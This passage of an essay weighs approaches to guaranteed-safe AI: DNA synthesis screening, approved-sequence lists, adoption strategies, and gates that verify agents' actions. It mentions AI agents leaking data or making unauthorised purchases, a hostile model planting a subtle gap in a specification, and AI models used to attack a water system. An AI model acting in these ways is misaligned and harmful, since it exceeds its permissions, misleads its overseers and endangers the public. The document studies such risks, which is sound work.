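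An outside screening service also has to protect trade secrets. SecureDNA scrambles each window with a secret key before comparing it with the database, which is scrambled in the same way. Several servers each hold part of the key. In one arrangement, any three of five servers can scramble a window together, so the service keeps working if two are offline, and an attacker has to break into three before the key shares change. The supplier receives a signed, time-stamped record that the check took place, which is useful as a certificate of compliance but doesn't certify that the DNA is harmless.

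Even perfectly enforced screening is limited by its database. AI protein design tools have exposed gaps in screening, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* discusses. Developers have since updated their screening software, which improved detection but left it incomplete. Google DeepMind has also shown that it can watermark AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A supplier could use a watermark to identify where a design came from, but not to determine whether it is safe.

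### The objection from biology

Hatfield-Dodds took Tegmark and Omohundro to mean that a synthesizer must prove its DNA safe for humans, and objected that such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists don't yet know what much of the DNA and RNA in the human body does, and the proof would also need quantum chemistry.

Dickson makes a similar argument about simulation. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms, which was about the limit at the time. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if human cells were as simple as that one and didn't interact.

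A supplier can refuse to make a virus without predicting how ill it would make someone, so it doesn't need the detailed simulation of the whole body that the calculation rules out.

Omohundro replied that the proposal never included an automatic judgement of which sequences are safe. He said a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would refuse all others. The 2023 paper is less clear than he suggests, because it also called for AI systems that design biological molecules to produce only designs "provably safe for humans". Proving that a design is safe requires knowledge of biology, so the critics had some basis for their reading.

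The approved list answers their objection to the synthesizer, because the machine only has to look up a sequence. If A is the list, the proof must show that

the machine makes s only if s is in A.

The DNA is harmless only if the board is also right about every sequence in A. The board still needs to know biology, but it can limit the list to sequences that scientists have studied and used for years, which are far easier to judge than any sequence a customer might invent. The guarantee doesn't cover what people do with the DNA after it is synthesized, and Gronvall points out that synthesis isn't the only route to a dangerous pathogen.

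### What research would lose under an approved list

Current screening blocks only sequences that match a known concern, whereas an approved list would block every sequence that nobody has cleared. There are about 10¹⁸⁰ possible sequences of 300 letters, so a list could cover only a tiny fraction of them. A laboratory developing new enzymes or vaccines may need sequences that nobody has made before, and almost none of these would be on the list.

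If half of all orders were for unlisted sequences and each review cost £73, as a customer check on a flagged order does today, review would cost an average of £36.50 per order, about 35 times the present cost of screening. Delay could be a bigger problem than cost. If every review took a week, a team that improves an enzyme over ten rounds, with new sequences in each, would need ten extra weeks.

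The board could reduce this burden by approving whole families of sequences, such as every version of a 300-letter gene with up to three changed letters. That family would contain about 120 million sequences, far more than anyone could test. The board would then have to predict their biological effects, and the list was meant to make such predictions unnecessary.

An approved list therefore suits laboratories that make the same sequences repeatedly, such as those that produce a standard diagnostic test. It would probably be too restrictive for exploratory research. A mixed system would be much less restrictive. The machine could make listed sequences immediately and send everything else through ordinary screening, but the stronger guarantee would apply only to the listed sequences.

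### A cautious model of cell entry

Nora Ammann proposes a way to screen new sequences without simulating a whole body. A virus has to enter human cells to infect someone. The model would check whether any protein encoded by the virus could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If no pair could, the virus can't infect a person. Each check would cover only a tiny patch of cell membrane.

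This is a sound over-approximation only if the model never misses an interaction that would let the virus in. Ammann acknowledges that the full plan is too hard for current capabilities. The model would also have to avoid false alarms across very many comparisons. Suppose human cells had 3,000 relevant surface proteins, and the model wrongly reported a possible interaction in one of every 10,000 harmless comparisons. If these errors were independent, the gate would refuse about 26 percent of orders for a single harmless protein. Hatfield-Dodds's doubt that sound over-approximations can be useful in practice is well founded here.

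Even with an accurate model, screening would block some useful products. Many gene therapies have to enter cells to work, and Ammann accepts that the basic rule would exclude some of them. She proposes developing antibodies against each potentially dangerous protein and refusing only the fragments for which no antibody can be found. Laboratories could then make more therapies, but safety would depend on detecting an outbreak and delivering the right antibodies in time. The rule also doesn't cover toxins, which can cause harm without infecting anyone.

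### An early domain for enforced screening

DNA synthesis is a good early domain for a gate that enforces screening. Companies already check orders, at an average cost of about £1. The new US policy will require many buyers to use synthesizers that block unauthorised jobs. Engineers could strengthen these machines by proving their software correct, without waiting for advances in biology.

Whether screening puts a supplier at a competitive disadvantage depends mainly on which suppliers have to do it. A supplier that skips screening saves money on every order, and NTI notes that one serving only private customers has little reason to pay for it. Within the United States, a law requiring every supplier to screen would remove much of the advantage of skipping it. Verified software alone would not, because few customers want a proof about the machine that made their DNA.

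An approved list has a narrower early use in laboratories where AI systems run experiments unattended. The AI could order listed sequences freely, and a person would have to authorise anything new. That would slow the most inventive work, but the laboratory could automate its routine work without trusting the AI to judge what is dangerous. Nobody can currently prove that an arbitrary new sequence is harmless, but that should not delay the installation of simpler checks.

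## Strategic bets on how adoption will come

A law that makes every DNA supplier screen its orders removes the advantage of skipping the check. People who want guaranteed-safe AI disagree about whether it needs a law like that or could spread without one. Their strategies amount to five different bets:

| Route to adoption | Main supporters | Penalty it can tolerate | Where it starts | What would show it wrong |
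|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Max Tegmark | Very large, because unverified rivals are illegal | Verified software, then all advanced AI | Governments license AI without asking for numerical bounds |
| Voluntary agreement | David Dalrymple in 2024 | About five-sixths of profit for ten years | Industries such as power and logistics | A gated system pays, and frontier developers still ignore it |
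| Hardening critical systems | Nora Ammann in 2026 | Moderate, because operators must be willing to install the result | Cybersecurity | Attacks succeed as often as before |
| Software market | Martin Kleppmann, Leo de Moura, verification firms | Almost none | Widely used software | Proofs become cheap, and companies still prefer tests |
| Part of a portfolio | Zac Hatfield-Dodds | Little, because people can use other methods instead | Wherever verified software already works better | Gates cover nearly all dangerous uses of general AI |

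### A legal requirement

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed making artificial general intelligence (AGI) illegal unless it has quantitative safety bounds. AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Tegmark compares this requirement to medicine, where a company can't sell a drug without figures for its side effects.

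The comparison also shows why tests alone could not establish the bound. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the company can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A developer cannot run 3,000 trials of a global catastrophe, so it would have to calculate the risk from a world model. This is the best argument for requiring guaranteed-safe AI by law. But nobody has such a model for general-purpose AI, so the law would at first effectively ban general-purpose AI.

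Tegmark's risk estimate would justify giving up most of AI's value for safety. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he calculated a 90 percent probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. If that means a 90 percent chance of losing everything, a safe alternative that keeps more than 10 percent of AI's value is the better choice.

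Tegmark expects it to keep much more. In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, he proposes that people use the most powerful neural networks to discover new methods but never deploy the networks themselves. AI would write out the methods as ordinary programs with proofs. In an early example, his group trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted its method as Python code, and proved that the method works for all numbers. AI systems that had to write both a program and its proof from a specification succeeded in 82 percent of tasks in the language Dafny, but only 27 percent in Lean. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to write out a larger share of what they have learned. If he is wrong, his plan would lose much of what makes AI valuable, such as face recognition.

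Political support for restricting AI grew in 2026. In September, Tegmark said that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Days later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require approval before deployment. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

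Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* might do little for guaranteed-safe AI even if it passed. It calls for "clear rules and model review processes", which need not include a numerical bound. Tegmark has also loosened his public request. In his first talk he wanted harm to be physically impossible, and dismissed proof in the weak sense of "persuading some judge". But Fortune (2025) quotes him asking for an "FDA for AI", modeled on the US drug regulator, which would require companies to convince experts that their models are safe. If ordinary tests can convince the experts, such a rule would give gated AI no advantage.

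The bill could even rule out some gated systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, points out that the bill would outlaw any system with one of six traits. One is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models already have. A company could not put such a model behind a gate, because possessing it would be illegal. A law designed for guaranteed-safe AI would instead regulate what the AI can do to the outside world.

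Other critics object to requiring any form of approval before sale. In a debate with Tegmark, the policy analyst Dean Ball stressed experimentation, competition and practical obstacles, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. A regulator that demanded proof too early could prevent the experiments that would make proof possible. Legal limits on advanced AI became more plausible in 2026, but there was little sign that legislators will demand quantitative guarantees.

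### Voluntary agreement

In 2024, Dalrymple bet that developers would agree to use gates once they saw that gated AI could be profitable. The best argument for this bet is that people are unlikely to agree on a standard that no product has met. Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, said in ARIA (2024) that a proof of concept would "materially change how we think about AI safety". The bet could work even if gating carried a large penalty, because in Dalrymple's game two developers would both give up most of their profit for a decade to avoid a shared disaster.

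However, even after a profitable demonstration, a frontier developer would need a reason to believe that its rivals will accept gates too.

This bet became less likely to succeed in 2026. ARIA cancelled the industrial demonstrations before anyone ran them, and Ammann now considers a timely international consensus less likely. In September, however, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026) welcomed these calls in *Statement* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. But countries could coordinate in other ways, such as by limiting computing power, so the calls are better evidence for some agreement than for one based on gates.

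Ammann's 2026 thesis presents a more modest version of Dalrymple's idea. Ammann still expects working systems with guarantees to change what engineers and regulators think is achievable, and describes this influence as slow but durable. It may be too slow for AI, whose abilities grow several-fold in a year.

### Hardening critical systems first

Ammann's current strategy is to make society harder to attack, beginning with software. Every verified component protects its users immediately, even if no AI developer agrees to a gate. She already made part of this argument in 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*. She said that a concerted effort could produce verifiably bug-free code within a few years and close off a whole route for cyberattacks, which would make society less vulnerable to AI accidents, misuse and loss of control. She accepted that cautious specifications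 would sacrifice some performance at first, and expected people to refine them over time.

Recent attacks and bug discoveries support her choice of domain. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers also used Claude and GPT models to try to break into the water system that serves more than five million people around Monterrey, Mexico. Galois argues that defenders can't keep up by fixing bugs, because they have to find all of them and an attacker needs only one. Galois sells verification work, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

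Suppose a program has 400 exploitable bugs and its owner fixes 99 percent of them. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of finding each of the remaining four, the chance of a break-in is

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76 percent.

If the owner misses only one bug, the chance falls to 30 percent. Owners can also run the same AI tools as attackers, and do it before they release the program. Fixing bugs might therefore be enough for software that rarely changes. Galois' argument is stronger for software that changes every week, but the proofs for that software would also need frequent repairs, so verification is the better choice only if AI can make those repairs quickly.

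Ammann's thesis assumes that AI agents can do much of the modelling and proving without people having to trust them blindly. She acknowledges that how much they will help is uncertain, because it depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. A hostile model could, for example, suggest a specification with a subtle gap. Her team therefore plans to keep checking whether frontier models are likely to remain steerable through 2030. So hardening critical systems depends partly on other research into making AI trustworthy.

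### Adoption by the software market

Kleppmann, a computer scientist, expects formal verification to become mainstream without a law or treaty. He argues that AI makes proofs cheaper and gives companies a new reason to want them. With a proof, they could use AI-written code without reading it, just as programmers now use a compiler without reading the machine code it produces. He suspects the main limit will soon be culture rather than technology, because engineers will have to realise that these methods have become practical.

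De Moura, who created Lean, described the gap in February 2026 in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* His example was a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of Linux, but AI could not yet prove it correct. He wrote of AI's rewriting of the world's software that "no one is formally verifying the result". By November, AI had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries and for the core of Signal. These projects strongly support the prediction that proofs would become cheaper.

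Many people who make this prediction have a stake in it. De Moura is a vice-president at AWS, which builds verified software for its cloud business, and chief architect of the organisation that develops Lean. Theorem, Galois and Runtime Verification all sell verification. They may still be right, and outsiders can check the proofs themselves. De Moura said in an interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), that people can export a Lean proof and run it through several checkers, two of which are verified.

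The evidence that customers want proofs is weaker. In February 2026, the security company StrongDM announced that AI agents would write, test and release its software without human code review. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, StrongDM's engineers write specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the scores. The company abandoned human review, as Kleppmann hoped companies would, but it relied on tests instead of proofs. If even a security company considers tests good enough, many others probably will too.

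A proof therefore has to be worth more than good automated testing. Suppose the bugs in a component would cause $50,000 of damage. Tests cost $1,000 and reduce the damage to $5,000, while a proof costs $4,100 and reduces it to $500. The proof costs $3,100 more and prevents another $4,500 of damage, so a developer who pays for all the damage should buy it. A developer who pays for a tenth of the damage saves $450 and will choose tests unless the proof costs less than $1,450. Liability rules could therefore matter as much as further progress in AI, even for a bet that the market will drive adoption.

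### A place in a wider portfolio

The strongest argument for a portfolio is Hatfield-Dodds's point that verified software can't replace every learned system, so people still need other ways to control the rest. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Researchers might do better to spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong and why.

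Many supporters of guaranteed-safe AI also want a portfolio of methods. In the 2024 interview, Ammann described an "anytime portfolio", in which researchers prepare the best methods they can for each date when dangerous AI might arrive. If it arrives tomorrow, people will have to rely on today's tests, but if it takes five years, they may also have stronger guarantees. The practical disagreement is over how much money and talent verification should get.

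The results of 2026 fit Hatfield-Dodds's expectations fairly well. AI made proofs about software much easier to produce, but those proofs don't show how the models that wrote them will behave. This bet is the hardest to refute, because almost any success or failure of verification is compatible with using several methods. It would be wrong only if gates came to cover nearly everything dangerous that general AI does, which would leave little for other methods to do.

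### From narrow uses to general AI

Most of these bets begin with narrow uses, so their effect on general-purpose AI depends on whether success there spreads to broader uses. Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggested in the 2024 interview that secure hardware could serve as a test bed before wider domains. Ammann contrasted reusable world models and specifications with safety tests, which people have to repeat for every new AI model. Her 2026 thesis compares ARIA's toolkit to the relational model of databases, a 1970 idea on which others built an industry. She expects the most important applications to come from people outside the programme after it ends.

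Shared tools reduce only part of the cost. If the tools cost F in total and each domain needs its own model and specification at cost d, the average cost for n domains is

F/n + d.

With F at £20 million and d at £2 million, the first domain costs £22 million. The average cost per domain falls to £4 million for ten domains and £2.2 million for a hundred, but never below £2 million. AI could also reduce d, at least where people know what to specify. A general-purpose assistant has thousands of uses, and for many of them, such as advice on a personal problem, nobody could write an adequate specification.

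Developers could also adopt the tools without the gates. Dalrymple told ARIA that frontier developers could use the open-source toolkit to train their models, because a proof checker gives feedback that is hard to cheat. Those models would get better at writing proofs, and perhaps at reasoning in general, but their developers could still release them without a gate. Wide use of the toolkit would therefore not show that anyone had accepted limits on general AI.

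Gates that check agents' actions offer a more promising link. Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, cites AI agents that leaked data or made unauthorised purchases, and argues that a program should verify that each action is safe before an agent is allowed to take it. The agent can be a general-purpose model, because the specification only has to cover effects such as payments, deleted files and messages to outsiders. Ciliberto's group designed its travel contracts on the same principle. A law firm could use such a gate to stop an AI agent from sending a client's file to a stranger, but not to check whether the agent's legal advice was correct.

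Other organisations would also have to recognise the certificates, because a proof has value only where others will rely on it, as Ammann's thesis notes. If banks and insurers accepted the same certificate for an agent's payments, a company could build one gate and use it with all of them, but it would incur d again for every partner that demanded its own specification.

Successes in narrow domains are therefore more likely to lead to guarantees about which actions general-purpose agents are allowed to take than to guarantees about what they say. Good evidence of this would be a frontier developer selling agents with a gate on their actions switched on by default, and customers leaving it on even when it blocks something they wanted.
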